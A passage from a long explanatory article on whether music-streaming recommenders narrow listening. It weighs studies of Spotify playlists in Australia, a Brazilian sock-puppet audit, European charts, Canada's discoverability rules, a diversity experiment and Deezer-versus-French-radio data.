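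Researchers from Swinburne University and the University of Melbourne then checked the claim for Spotify. In *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?*, Malik and Morrow (2026) found no evidence that it is, but say that Spotify's algorithms help keep lesser-known artists from breaking through.

### What the Australian analysis measured

In February 2025, Malik and Morrow collected data on 5,000 Spotify playlists through Chartmetric, a company that tracks artists on streaming services and social media. The playlists came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Ireland and Jamaica. Spotify's editors compiled some of them, and software compiled the others. The dataset covers 12,333 artists and 2.27 million tracks. The Victorian Music Development Office, which supports the music industry in the Australian state of Victoria, paid for the work.

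The algorithmic playlists used only a quarter as many different tracks as the editorial ones, and their make-up in every country was very similar to that in the United States. Established artists (those Chartmetric classes as legendary, superstar or mainstream) made 77% of the American tracks and 22% of the Australian ones.

The last two figures describe the tracks in the dataset, not Spotify's recommendations. Spread over 5,000 playlists, 2.27 million tracks would average more than 450 per list even if no song appeared twice, and most playlists are far shorter. The dataset therefore probably includes much of the artists' back catalogues. The 22% shows that Australia has few stars, but it doesn't measure how often Spotify recommends Australians. Malik and Morrow's article doesn't give the share of playlist places that went to Australian artists, which would be the most direct test of the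 musicians' complaint.

The finding about different tracks is hard to interpret without knowing how many playlists of each kind there were. If editors had made 4,000 of the playlists and algorithms 1,000, all equally long and varied, the algorithmic playlists would contain about a quarter as many different tracks for that reason alone. Personalised playlists also differ for every user, so a sample of them misses most of what the algorithms recommend.

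The similarity between countries is stronger evidence, but its cause is uncertain. Malik and Morrow argue that the American audience is so large that its taste becomes the norm. Limelight's *New research examines Australian music in Spotify algorithms* cites figures from their full report of 115 million active users in North America and 12.5 million in Australia. If 40% of the Australians and 2% of the North Americans played an Australian song, it would have 7.3 million listeners. An American song played by 10% of users in both places would have 12.75 million. A ranking by combined listeners would put the American song first, even for Australians, who are four times as likely to play the Australian one.

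Collaborative filtering can avoid this mistake by learning that people who play other Australian acts also play this song. Outsiders can't see how much weight Spotify gives to overall popularity. Limelight also reports a 99% match between American and global genre preferences, but this is weak evidence about preferences for artists, since Australian and American rock bands belong to the same genre.

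Malik and Morrow go on to argue that the feedback loop keeps adding to the lead of established American artists. This is an inference, because they looked at playlists in a single month and could not observe any artist gaining or losing ground. They also inferred that algorithms are less likely to recommend the less-established Australians behind the other 78% of tracks.

### How ranking by past plays enlarges a lead

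The rich-get-richer argument depends on popularity bias, the extent to which a recommender offers more hits than listeners would choose themselves. A playlist full of hits isn't necessarily biased, because people like hits. If hits make up 40% of the music a person picks and 70% of what a recommender offers, the bias is 30 percentage points.

Suppose an app ranks three songs by past plays, and listeners like all three equally. They tend to tap whatever is at the top, so of every 300 plays, 180 go to the first song, 90 to the second and 30 to the third.

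| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at the start | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| Plays after one week | 290 | 190 | 120 |
| Plays after ten weeks | 1,910 | 1,000 | 390 |
| Share of plays at the start | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Share of plays after ten weeks | 58% | 30% | 12% |

A's lead over B grows from 10 plays to 910. If C had started with 21 more plays, it would have taken and kept first place. An artist with a small home audience is likely to start behind, and may stay behind even if listeners would have liked the music just as much. Real recommenders personalise their rankings, which weakens the effect.

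### Four invented listeners in Brazil

Malik and Morrow compared playlists between countries. For his bachelor's thesis at the Federal University of Uberlândia in Brazil, *Auditoria de Sistemas de Inteligência Artificial em Plataformas de Streaming*, Oliveira Júnior (2026) tested whether Spotify gives different people different music. He ran what researchers call a sock puppet audit, using four fake accounts. He gave each account 200 songs to suit an invented person and had it play music for about 40 hours. In late April 2026 he collected the six personalised playlists, called Daily Mixes, that Spotify made for each account.

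He measured popularity by the number of listeners on Last.fm. The last two columns compare the typical (median) artist and song in the Daily Mixes with those in the original 200 songs.

| Profile | Music supplied | Different artists, before and after | Listeners per artist | Listeners per song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatriz | current Brazilian hits | 94 → 121 | +6% | −23% |
| Daniel | instrumental lo-fi for concentration | 99 → 115 | +131% | −24% |
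| Sofia | obscure experimental music | 27 → 90 | −18% | +405% |
| Ricardo | classic rock and older Brazilian music | 18 → 126 | −34% | +112% |

The four sets of recommendations contained 452 artists, and no artist appeared in more than one set. When Oliveira Júnior assigned the songs to the profiles at random, the average Jaccard index between two profiles was 0.142, compared with 0 in the real mixes. But random assignment is a weak baseline, and the original song lists had no artists in common either. Spotify thus maintained the separation between four profiles that he had designed to be very different. Their genres became slightly more similar, with the index for genre tags rising from 0.128 to 0.154.

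Sofia's mixes had slightly less popular artists than her original list but much better-known songs, so Spotify seems to have offered her the hits of lesser-known artists. Daniel's mixes had more popular artists than his original list, while Ricardo's had less popular ones. Oliveira Júnior suggests that Spotify moves everyone towards a middling level of popularity, but adds that the pattern could be regression to the mean. Ricardo's original artists had a median of 4.4 million listeners, so almost any new artist would be less popular.

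Four accounts and one collection are very little evidence about a service with hundreds of millions of users. The accounts also played music in a mode that mixes in Spotify's own suggestions, so the recommender had already influenced the listening history it was learning from. Oliveira Júnior had to use Last.fm because Spotify had stopped supplying popularity and genre data to small developers' apps like his.

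His results are compatible with the Australian ones. Metal fans in Sydney and Seattle could receive almost the same playlist, while neither would get any of the same artists as a lo-fi fan next door. Recommendations would then differ by taste but hardly by country, which is bad for local music even if it keeps listeners' tastes from becoming more alike.

### Local songs in national charts

Page and Dalla Riva (2023), in *'Glocalisation' of Music Streaming within and across Europe*, found that local songs became more common in the charts in much of Europe, whereas one would expect them to disappear if streaming pushed every country towards American taste. They compared the top ten songs in ten countries in 2012, when downloads dominated, with those in 2017 and 2022. In eight countries, the local share in 2022 was at least as high as in both earlier years.

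| Country | Local songs in the top ten, 2012 | Local songs in the top ten, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 | 7 |
| Italy | 3 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 3 |
| Ireland | 0 | 0 |
| Spain, counting all Spanish-speaking countries | 6 | 9 |
| Portugal, counting all Portuguese-speaking countries | 3 | 5 |

With only ten songs counted, each one changes the share by ten percentage points. The Netherlands had six local songs in 2017 but three in 2022. The earlier figures also come from a different source than those for 2022. Still, Poland's rise from one song to seven is too large to attribute to one star, and only seven of the 42 Polish artists in the country's top 100 had more than one song there. Page and Dalla Riva (2024) report in a follow-up, *Big European countries are the winners in the latest music 'glocalisation' trends*, that the trend became more pronounced in 2023.

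Local music does worse in some English-speaking countries. Only three songs in Ireland's top 100 for 2022 were Irish. New Zealand music made up 3.8% of streams in New Zealand in the 2025 financial year, down by about a third since 2021, according to Massey University's *Spotify Wrapped ghosted NZ music again*. *Down and Under Pressure*, an academic study of best-selling artists in Australia from 2000 to 2023, describes a decline of local acts over that period, which began long before Spotify arrived.

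Spotify replies that Australians streamed Australian artists 223 million more times in 2025 than in 2024. Across 12.5 million users, that is about 18 more plays each over the year. The local share of streams could still have fallen if plays of foreign music grew faster.

Page attributes the difference between countries to language, arguing that recommenders can sort music by language but ignore geography. Music Business Worldwide's *Australian local music is in decline, and UK, Canada aren't far behind* reports his figures for Denmark, where 15 of the top 20 songs and 16 of the top 20 albums were Danish. Collaborative filtering could produce this pattern without any language labels. Few people outside Denmark play Danish songs, so these songs share an audience and lie close together in an embedding, and the system recommends others to someone who plays one. Australian songs share listeners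 with American and British ones, so they compete with far more artists.

### Why the charts can rise while small artists lose

A top ten covers only a few songs, and recommendations matter most to artists far outside it. Suppose people in a country play songs 1,000 times a day, and 100 of those plays are of top-ten songs. At first, local artists get 30 of those 100 plays and 270 of the other 900. Later they get 70 of the 100 but only 200 of the 900. Their share of top-ten plays has risen from 30% to 70%, while their share of all listening has fallen from 30% to 27%.

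There are hints of such a split in Page and Dalla Riva's own data. The local share shrinks as the chart gets longer, and in Britain and France local songs were a majority of the top ten but a minority of the top 100. They had no earlier figures for the longer charts, so they could not tell whether the local share of those charts was rising or falling. None of these studies measured both charts and recommendations in the same country.

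Hits also don't depend mainly on recommenders. Page and Dalla Riva reprint figures from Britain's competition regulator showing that editorial and algorithmic playlists supplied 15% to 30% of streams on Spotify and Apple Music. Most of the rest came from users' own playlists, searches and album pages. Local record companies can promote a national star through TikTok, concerts and television, and listeners then search for the song. An unknown act has fewer ways to reach new listeners, so an unfavourable ranking hurts it more.

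### Canada's move from radio quotas to discoverability

Governments have long protected local music on the radio with quotas. In Canada, at least 35% of the popular music that stations broadcast each week must be Canadian. Australia also has radio quotas but, as The New Daily (2025) points out, none for streaming services. A regulator can check a radio quota by going through a station's playlist, but a streaming service has no single playlist because each user sees different suggestions and can search for anything.

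Canada's Online Streaming Act, in force since April 2023, calls for discoverability. On 21 May 2026 the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2026), published a framework that defines the term. Under the framework, Canadian and Indigenous works must be available and visible to audiences, including people who aren't looking for them. Services should put these works in general playlists and recommendations, not only in special Canadian sections, and measure how often users see and play them.

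The framework sets no percentage. The CRTC says it is too early to set one, because the industry has no agreed way to measure visibility and because the songs in a service's "Canadian" playlist may not meet the legal definition of Canadian music. Each service will instead negotiate its own conditions, starting with a baseline measurement. The CRTC is also considering music in a separate proceeding and may add rules there. In October the CRTC (2026) released a free database for identifying Canadian music, which should help with the problem of definition.

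The Digital Media Association (DIMA), which represents music streaming services, objects that listeners should decide for themselves what to discover. In *Let Canadians Choose* (2026), DIMA also complains that the CRTC issued its framework before finishing its work on audio. Page and Dalla Riva suggest that regulation could reverse the gains they say unregulated streaming has brought to local music in Europe. Their data can't show whether they are right, because France kept its radio quota for French-language songs throughout the period, and Irish music gained nothing from the same unregulated services.

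Discoverability also concerns an artist's nationality, not their fame, so a service could raise its Canadian numbers by recommending a few established stars more often. That would do little for unknown acts or for the range of music people hear.

The rules have become part of a trade dispute between Canada and the United States. Canadian negotiators had refused to include changes to the discoverability rules when trade talks collapsed in August 2026, according to press reports cited by the law professor Michael Geist in *Culture Off the Table?* (2026). The CRTC then said that it would go ahead with the rules but had not yet set dates for its proceedings (BNN Bloomberg, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules*, 2026). In November, an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple raised the rules with American negotiators again (Collins, *Big tech sent a wish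 list to U.S. trade negotiators*, 2026). The CRTC plans its first review after three years of measurement and reporting, so even if the conditions took effect in 2027, the results would not be available before about 2030.

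## Recommendations meant to widen taste: an experiment with electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, tested whether recommendations can change people's attitude to music they seldom play. They gave 110 people a short mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks. Those who heard many styles looked up more of the music than those who heard only one. But a month after the mixes stopped, neither group was reliably more open to electronic music than before.

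### Twenty mixes in four weeks

The researchers recruited people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them used Spotify, listened to music for more than an hour a day and said they didn't listen to electronic music very often. The researchers excluded anyone who recognised too many electronic music artists and genres.

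The participants already had some familiarity with electronic music. Because of technical problems, the researchers could collect listening records from only 66 of them. On average, these 66 played 1,479 tracks over the 12 weeks of the study, of which 56 were electronic, mostly house and EDM by stars such as David Guetta and Avicii.

For the mixes, the team collected 1,444 tracks from 20 electronic genres, leaving out the best-known and the most obscure. Software turned the sound of each track into an embedding, which placed tracks that sounded alike close together, regardless of artist. The team then grouped each track with its three nearest neighbours and joined 45-second excerpts of the four into a three-minute mix.

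Half the participants received 20 mixes of trance, a fast, danceable style. The other half received one mix from each of the 20 genres, which ranged from ambient to video-game music. For this group, the genre changed from day to day rather than within a mix, because the researchers feared that jumping between very different styles within three minutes would annoy people and make them drop out.

The study began with four weeks of ordinary listening and ended with another four weeks without mixes. The researchers matched the two groups for familiarity with electronic music and attitudes to it. After removing people who missed too many sessions or questionnaires, they analysed data from 94 participants, 45 in the varied group and 49 in the trance group. Participants who completed every session heard only an hour of music in total.

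### Curiosity rose, but openness did not last

After each mix, participants could open a YouTube playlist with the full tracks. They weren't paid to do this, so opening the playlist is a fair sign of curiosity. The team used YouTube so that these plays wouldn't lead Spotify's recommender to suggest more electronic music.

| Measure | Varied mixes | Trance only |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the playlist, typical session | 15 | 9 |
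| Playlist views, typical session | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Open to an hour of electronic music a week or more, at the start | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| The same, a month after the last mix | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| Agreement that electronic music is varied (1 to 5), as recalled from before the study | 3.02 | 3.19 |
| The same, at the end | 4.21 | 3.85 |

About a third of the varied group opened the playlist after a typical session, compared with a fifth of the trance group. A randomly chosen session from the varied group would have more openings than one from the trance group 77% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Some people in the varied group looked up mixes they had disliked. The trance group liked its mixes slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

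The study's clearest result is for curiosity, but its statistical test treats the 20 sessions as independent even though the same few dozen people took part in all of them. Curiosity about the playlists also declined in both groups over the weeks.

To measure openness, the researchers asked people whether they would be willing to hear an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each yes scored one point. Openness rose slightly after the four weeks of mixes, with an effect size of 0.54, where 0.50 means no change. The p-value was 0.10, so a rise like this would occur about one time in ten if the mixes had no effect. A month later the effect size was 0.52 and the change was no longer significant.

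The percentages in the table look more encouraging than this, partly because fewer people answered at the end. They imply that 37 of 49 people in the trance group were open to an hour a week at the start and 36 of 44 at the end, so the share rose although the number fell.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their openness changed. The estimated advantage of the varied mixes was 0.1 points on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.27, so the true figure could plausibly lie between a disadvantage of 0.4 and an advantage of 0.6. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Scores also had little room to rise, since the typical participant started at 4 out of 5.

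The implicit association test measured reactions that people might not report. Participants sorted pleasant words, unpleasant words and the names of electronic genres as fast as they could, and their speed showed whether they associated the genres with pleasant or unpleasant things. The typical score fell from 0.065 to 0.008, and a month later it was still below its starting level. Porcaro and colleagues interpret this as listeners letting go of positive and negative attachments, although they counted any score between −0.25 and 0.25 as neutral, so the typical participant was already neutral at the start. Names such as "vaporwave" may also have meant little to the participants, because nobody told them which genres they were hearing.

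People's beliefs about the music changed more clearly. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, and by the end only about half did. The trance group's answers hardly changed. The varied group also moved further towards seeing electronic music as varied and suited to many situations, although participants gave their "before" answers to those questions from memory at the end of the study.

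People can learn that a genre is broader than they thought without playing more of it, and the researchers did not report whether anyone played more electronic music afterwards. They used the listening records to describe people's habits. The study also had no group that heard no mixes, so changes that both groups shared could have come from answering the same questionnaire six times.

### Trading liking against distance

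Porcaro and colleagues could choose every track in advance. A streaming service has to add variety to rankings that already exist for each of its users, and a common way to do this is to re-rank the songs. The recommender first predicts how much the listener will like each candidate. It then builds the list one song at a time, giving credit both for predicted liking and for distance from the songs already chosen:

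score = (1 − w) × predicted liking + w × distance from the nearest song already on the list

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much variety counts. Distance can be 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two songs.

Suppose a listener mostly plays house, and the recommender must pick three songs out of four with w set to 0.5. The table gives each song's position in an embedding.

| Song | Position | Predicted liking | Distance from house song 1 | Score for second place |
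|---|---|---|---|---|
| House song 1 | (4, 3) | 0.90 | – | already chosen |
| House song 2 | (3, 4) | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.445 |
| Disco song | (5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| Soul song | (4, −3) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.660 |

The list is empty at first, so the best-liked song, house song 1, takes first place. For second place, house song 2 scores only 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.445, because it almost duplicates house song 1. The soul song scores 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.66 and takes second place. For third place, the recommender measures each remaining song's distance from the nearer of the two chosen songs. The disco song is 0.20 from both, so its score stays at 0.475, and it places ahead of house song 2, which stays at 0.445.

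Ranking by predicted liking alone would have given house, house and disco. Re-ranking gives house, soul and disco, and lowers the average predicted liking from 0.83 to 0.75. With w at 0.2, re-ranking would not have changed the list, so a service can truthfully advertise a variety setting that changes nothing for many listeners.

No formula gives the right value of w. A service that chose it by counting plays would probably set it low for people with narrow habits, because ranking by similarity raised their plays most in Spotify's experiment with decade playlists. The predictions also tend to be least reliable for music a person has never tried, which is where variety matters most. Knight argues for some error in recommendations, which would get past this problem by luck, whereas re-ranking adds unfamiliar songs on purpose.

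The method can also spread variety over time, as the varied mixes did. The recommender would compare each candidate with the songs it had suggested over the past month, so it could offer soul one evening and house another without mixing them.

### How people enter a genre that is new to them

A service that wants to introduce a listener to a genre also has to decide which songs to recommend first. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) studied how 4,070 Deezer users began listening to unfamiliar music in 2022. They grouped tracks into 128 clusters by which songs users put on the same playlists, and treated a cluster as new to a user who had played nothing from it during their first six months in the data.

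The first track people played from a new cluster tended to be one of its more popular songs, about 26% above the cluster's average on a logarithmic scale. In a cluster where the typical track has 1,000 plays, that means about 6,000. Over the next nine tracks, people moved to less popular songs that were also more typical of the cluster. A first song may therefore be a crossover hit that sounds a little like the music a person already knows.

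The data on these first steps cover successful introductions better than failed ones. Moscati and colleagues dropped any track that a person played only once during the year, which removed most of the songs people tried and disliked. They also did not separate chosen plays from recommended ones, so a recommender with popularity bias could account for some of the early hits. A genre could also count as new to someone who had heard it for years on the radio. The study followed people only into new clusters, so it can't show how their steps there differ from those they take in a genre they already know.

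In a survey, the same users rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that unfamiliar styles intrigued them. Those who answered 4 entered about 8.5 new clusters in the week after the first six months, compared with about 7 for those who answered 1. The overall correlation was only 0.06, so a service can learn very little about how much people explore from what they say about their curiosity. More curious users also started with slightly less popular songs.

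Porcaro and colleagues removed the best-known tracks from their mixes to keep familiarity from affecting the ratings. This probably made the mixes a harder introduction to electronic music, since participants in both groups rated sessions higher when they sounded more familiar. A recommender meant to widen taste may have to start with popular songs and move on to others later, even though this looks like popularity bias in the first week.

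### What Spotify users can change themselves

Listeners used to influence their recommendations mostly by playing, skipping and saving songs. Spotify has added several more direct controls. One of the older ones lets people exclude some of their listening from the record Spotify uses for recommendations. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) gives the example of parents who have to play the theme song of the children's series *Bluey* repeatedly and then find it affecting their *Discover Weekly*.

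In March 2026 Spotify announced an editable version of the Taste Profile, its summary of what a listener likes. It tested the feature in New Zealand and in September began offering it to paying subscribers aged 18 and over in the United States. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), a listener reads the summary and types a request, such as more contemporary jazz or less of a passing obsession. Suggestions on the Home screen usually change within a few hours. Spotify treats these requests as guidance, so a listener can't use them to ban an artist or guarantee that one will appear.

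*Release Radar*, a personalised playlist of new songs released every Friday, gained options in July. InternetUA's *Spotify оновив Release Radar для покращення музичних рекомендацій* (2026) reports that up to five appear at the top of the list at once, including new artists, editors' picks, easy listening and pop. Spotify has also been testing Prompted Playlists, which software builds from a listener's written request. Creative Collaboration's *All to your liking* (2026) mentions a trial in the United States and Canada.

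None of these announcements and reports includes data on whether the controls widen what people hear. Hypebot cites Spotify's figure that 35% of discoveries in 2024 came through personalised recommendations, but it predates these features, and a discovery can be one more song in a familiar style. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* reports that more than 80% of listeners say personalisation is what they love most about the service, a measure of satisfaction.

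The controls could widen or narrow what people listen to. Someone can ask for more jazz or for less of everything except metal. The new-artists option on *Release Radar* could bring in dozens of unfamiliar names from a single genre, while the pop option narrows the list by design. Comparing people who use the controls with people who don't would be misleading, because those who type requests are probably more curious to begin with. Spotify could measure the effect better by offering a control to a random half of its users, as it did with podcast suggestions, and then comparing the listening of everyone in each half.

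Controls like these are also more useful to people who know that their plays shape their recommendations. For *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italian listeners aged 20 to 48 in the autumn of 2023. They concluded that the platforms are a familiar part of people's daily lives, but that people feel detached from the algorithms and lack a critical understanding of how they work.

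Porcaro and Monaldi did not test anyone's knowledge, so their interviews can't be used to estimate how many people understand recommendations. Each interview began with one broad question about algorithms and Italian music and lasted 17 minutes on average. The researchers looked at which emotionally loaded words people used together, and interpreted the groups using psychoanalytic ideas and the words' origins. For instance, "algorithm" fell into a group with "ranking", "piece" and "to create", which they read as formal, distant language. The two dimensions they used to map the words accounted for only about 13% of the variation.

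One interviewee explained collaborative filtering quite well. But someone can know roughly how a recommender works without realising that a month of sleep music will change next month's suggestions. Porcaro and Monaldi recommend that services explain how they choose suggestions and show listeners how their own actions affect those suggestions.

### The public-service argument and its critics

Giving listeners more control assumes that they should decide how widely they listen. Some scholars of media and computing want streaming services to meet a standard closer to that of public broadcasters such as the BBC. They object that recommenders treat taste as already formed and only try to predict it from past plays. People learn to like music partly by hearing it, so a service that picks much of what they hear also influences what they will like in a few years. On this view, the service has some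 of the duties of a good editor and should judge its recommendations both by whether people skip them and by whether they help taste develop.

Public broadcasters have also tried to serve minorities while giving the whole country something in common. Personalised playlists do little for the second aim, because even if two neighbours get the same song on the same day, neither knows it. Supporters of the public-service standard therefore want services to recommend some varied music to many people at once and tell them that they are sharing it. They also want more of the recommendations to come from human editors who know the fans of a genre and are accountable to them. In the late 1990s, BBC Radio 1 rebuilt itself around new music and little-known British acts because commercial stations had less reason to risk playing them.

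This argument changes what counts as a good answer to one of the three questions about narrowing, whether listeners are becoming more alike. Chayka and other critics of streaming think it is a loss if they are. Supporters of the public-service standard welcome it if what people share is varied, as in the example where all four listeners hear all four pieces. They would see the podcast experiment's results as mixed, since personalisation spread plays over more podcasts but left listeners with less in common.

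Critics reply that widening people's taste against their wishes is paternalistic. An adult who wants to hear the same five metal bands harms nobody, and it is unclear who should have the authority to decide that five is too few. A company that adopted a public broadcaster's mission of widening taste would do so without the broadcaster's accountability to a regulator and licence payers. Porcaro and colleagues, who favour recommenders that encourage discovery, also say that the function of these systems "should not be, to manipulate listeners towards specific artists or genres".

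Supporters can answer that no ranking is neutral. A service that puts the most similar songs first also steers its listeners, for commercial reasons they never agreed to. What people play may also differ from what they want, because tired people choose what is easy.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many listeners want their taste widened. In the Deezer survey, 38% agreed that unfamiliar styles intrigued them, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. People who answer an emailed survey about music are probably keener on music than the average listener. If these figures are even roughly right, widening everybody's recommendations by default would go against the stated wishes of about a quarter of users, while widening nobody's would fail a larger group.

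Optional controls avoid the charge of paternalism because people choose when to widen their listening. They work less well for someone who doesn't know what to ask for. A listener has to have heard of contemporary jazz to type "more contemporary jazz", whereas the people in Porcaro's varied group heard 20 genres without having to name any. Those people had also agreed to take part and were free to stop. A service could do the same by offering a month of unfamiliar music to anyone who signs up.

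## Deezer and French radio compared, 2019

Many radio stations repeat a short list of hits all day, unlike stations such as BBC Radio 1, which supporters of a public-service standard for streaming cite. *Follow the guides*, by Quentin Villermet and four colleagues, compares both kinds of station with the French streaming service Deezer, using the 2019 listening histories of 8,639 subscribers and the broadcast logs of 39 French stations from the same year. Most of the stations repeated songs far more than the subscribers did, but they often gave more airtime to less popular artists.

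### Who chose the songs

The subscribers were a random sample of people in France who paid for Deezer, had joined before the end of 2018 and were active in January 2019. Villermet and colleagues treated plays shorter than 30 seconds as skips and excluded them. This left about 51 million plays, an average of 5,900 per person, or 16 a day. One of the five authors worked at Deezer and the others at public research institutes in France and Germany.

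Deezer records how a person reached each song. Plays counted as listener-chosen if they came from the search bar, the person's favourites or their own playlists. Algorithmic plays came from software such as *Flow*, a continuous personal mix. Editorial plays came from staff playlists with names like "Rock & Chill", even if software had chosen which of these playlists to show the listener. Spotify's researchers had combined algorithmic and editorial plays, which the Deezer data separate. Overall, 79% of plays were listener-chosen, 14% algorithmic and 7% editorial.

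The researchers then sorted people by their mix of the three ways of reaching songs. Each person's shares add up to 100%, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one corner for each way. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to find four centres in this triangle and assign each person to the nearest one. The table gives the mix at each centre. The paper's names for the first two groups are "very organic" and "organic".

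| Kind of user | Number of users | Listener-chosen plays | Algorithmic plays | Editorial plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 5,381 (62%) | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| Mixed | 1,614 (19%) | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Algorithmic | 989 (11%) | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Editorial | 655 (8%) | 55% | 7% | 38% |

No natural gaps separate these groups, so they are more like income brackets than distinct types of person. Still, the table shows that most subscribers chose nearly everything themselves. Even the editorial users chose more than half of their plays themselves.

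Some of this chosen listening could have started with a recommendation. If someone hears a song on *Flow* and saves it, every later play from their library counts as listener-chosen. *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (Shakespeare and Roth, 2021) measured how often this happens by following 2,701 Deezer users for about two years. About two thirds of them were self-directed, and of the songs this group played by choice, only about 1% had first reached them through an algorithm and 2% through an editorial playlist. Among the algorithmic users, the figures were 8% and 3%. The true shares are somewhat higher, because the study gave less weight to songs that Deezer had recommended several times before the person chose them. Even so, recommendations seem unlikely to have supplied most of the music in people's libraries.

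### How often people repeat songs

Dispersion is the number of different songs a person played divided by their total plays. Someone who plays one song six times and four others once each has played five songs in ten plays, so their dispersion is 0.5. A person who never repeats a song has a dispersion of 1.

Dispersion falls as people listen more, because every replay adds to the total number of plays but not to the number of different songs. If a listener plays 500 favourite songs at random, about 316 of them will have come up at least once after 500 plays, so dispersion is about 0.63. After 5,000 plays, all 500 will have come up and dispersion is 0.10, although the listener's habits haven't changed. Villermet and colleagues found this decline among all four kinds of user. Their chart shows it clearly, although they write the opposite in one summary sentence. *Headphones on the wire* (2017),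 an earlier study by one of the five authors, found that the weight of repetition did not depend on how much people listened.

Among people who listened equally often, self-directed users repeated songs the most. Their average dispersion was 0.28, against 0.38 for mixed users, 0.39 for algorithmic users and 0.41 for editorial users. Shakespeare and Roth found the same order in their two-year sample, with about 0.15 for self-directed users and 0.23 or 0.24 for the others. The groups in that sample all averaged 18,000 to 20,000 plays, so the amount of listening can't explain the gap.

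Villermet and colleagues conclude that even moderate use of recommendations is associated with more exploration. The recommendations may not cause this, since a person who opens the app to hear a favourite album will search for it, and a person in the mood for something else may turn on *Flow*.

Shakespeare and Roth also measured how different each user's songs sounded, using Deezer's audio embedding. The average distance between a user's songs was 0.28 to 0.30 in every group. People who relied on recommendations played a larger number of different songs, but those songs did not sound noticeably more varied. This may be how the Deezer result fits with Spotify's finding that programmed listening was narrower than chosen listening.

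Villermet and colleagues deliberately left genre out of their measures. Genre labels are unreliable, and an average position in an embedding poorly describes people with several favourite genres. In *Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?*, Koppe (2021) quotes Manuel Moussallam, the author who worked at Deezer, as saying that the results could change a great deal depending on whether the singer Maître Gims is classified as pop or rap.

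The results for each way of reaching songs are weaker. In every group, people repeated songs most within the mode they used most, so algorithmic users had lower dispersion in their algorithmic plays than in their editorial plays. The researchers interpret this as specialisation, with people returning to familiar songs in their usual mode and exploring in the others. But the same pattern would appear even if nobody specialised. If the listener with 500 favourites chose among them at random, making 4,500 plays by searching and 500 through *Flow*, the dispersion would be 0.11 for the searches and 0.63 for *Flow*.

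### Algorithms, editors and star artists

The researchers measured popularity by ranking artists by their plays in the Deezer data and dividing the ranking into four groups, each with a quarter of all plays. The top group has 73 artists, who averaged about 175,000 plays each, while the bottom group has about 167,000 artists, who averaged about 76.

| Artists | Listener-chosen plays | Algorithmic plays | Editorial plays |
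|---|---|---|---|
| Top 73 | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Next 319 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Next 1,462 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| All others | 80% | 15% | 5% |

These percentages imply that the top 73 artists received about 16% of algorithmic plays, 26% of listener-chosen plays and roughly 30% of editorial plays. The bottom group received about 26%, 25% and 19%. Compared with listener-chosen plays, algorithmic plays went less to the top artists and more to those in the middle of the ranking, while editorial plays went more to the top artists.

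A recommender with strong popularity bias would probably produce the opposite result. This finding also supports the Leeds review's point that many musicians who complained about algorithms were really complaining about playlists that editors choose.

The pattern held for all four kinds of user. Even editorial users, who played more music by popular artists than the other groups, heard less-popular artists when an algorithm chose. So the difference can't be due only to people with obscure taste using algorithms more. But the same person may use the two modes for different purposes, for example searching for a star's new single and then playing *Flow* for the rest of the evening.

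### What the stations played

The 39 stations included the 15 national music stations with the largest audiences. The rest were specialised stations and web radios, which the researchers call a "relatively arbitrary selection". They matched about 83% of the songs broadcast to songs in the subscribers' histories. They used the artist's popularity on Deezer as the popularity of each matched song and excluded the other songs. The excluded songs are probably by lesser-known artists, so the figures likely understate how much music by such artists the stations played.

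Stations often have special programmes at certain times, so the researchers calculated dispersion for each hour of the day, for both stations and users, and averaged the results. The table shows the four kinds of user and the five stations for which they published detailed figures.

| | Dispersion | Top 73 artists | Next 319 | Next 1,462 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed users | 0.28 | 29% | 23% | 23% | 25% |
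| Mixed users | 0.38 | 22% | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| Algorithmic users | 0.39 | 17% | 27% | 29% | 27% |
| Editorial users | 0.41 | 29% | 30% | 22% | 19% |
| NRJ | 0.03 | 41% | 23% | 23% | 7% |
| Fun Radio | 0.04 | 18% | 61% | 13% | 8% |
| RFM | 0.10 | 7% | 27% | 36% | 30% |
| Radio Meuh | 0.23 | 0% | 2% | 16% | 82% |
| FIP | 0.60 | 2% | 7% | 20% | 71% |

The shares for NRJ add up to only 94%, so at least one of them is probably a misprint.

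Most of the 15 stations the researchers charted had a dispersion below 0.10, far below any group of users. Only FIP and France Musique, two publicly funded stations with eclectic music programming, repeated songs less than every group of users did. Hit stations like NRJ and Fun Radio were among those that repeated songs most. Fun Radio took 79% of its songs from the 392 most popular artists, compared with 44% to 59% for the four groups of users.

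FIP and Radio Meuh, which has a reputation for eclecticism, are the clearest examples of stations that play more music by less popular artists. Stations that repeated songs less also tended to play more artists from the bottom group, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. Radio Meuh was an exception because it played the least popular artists of all but repeated them fairly often.

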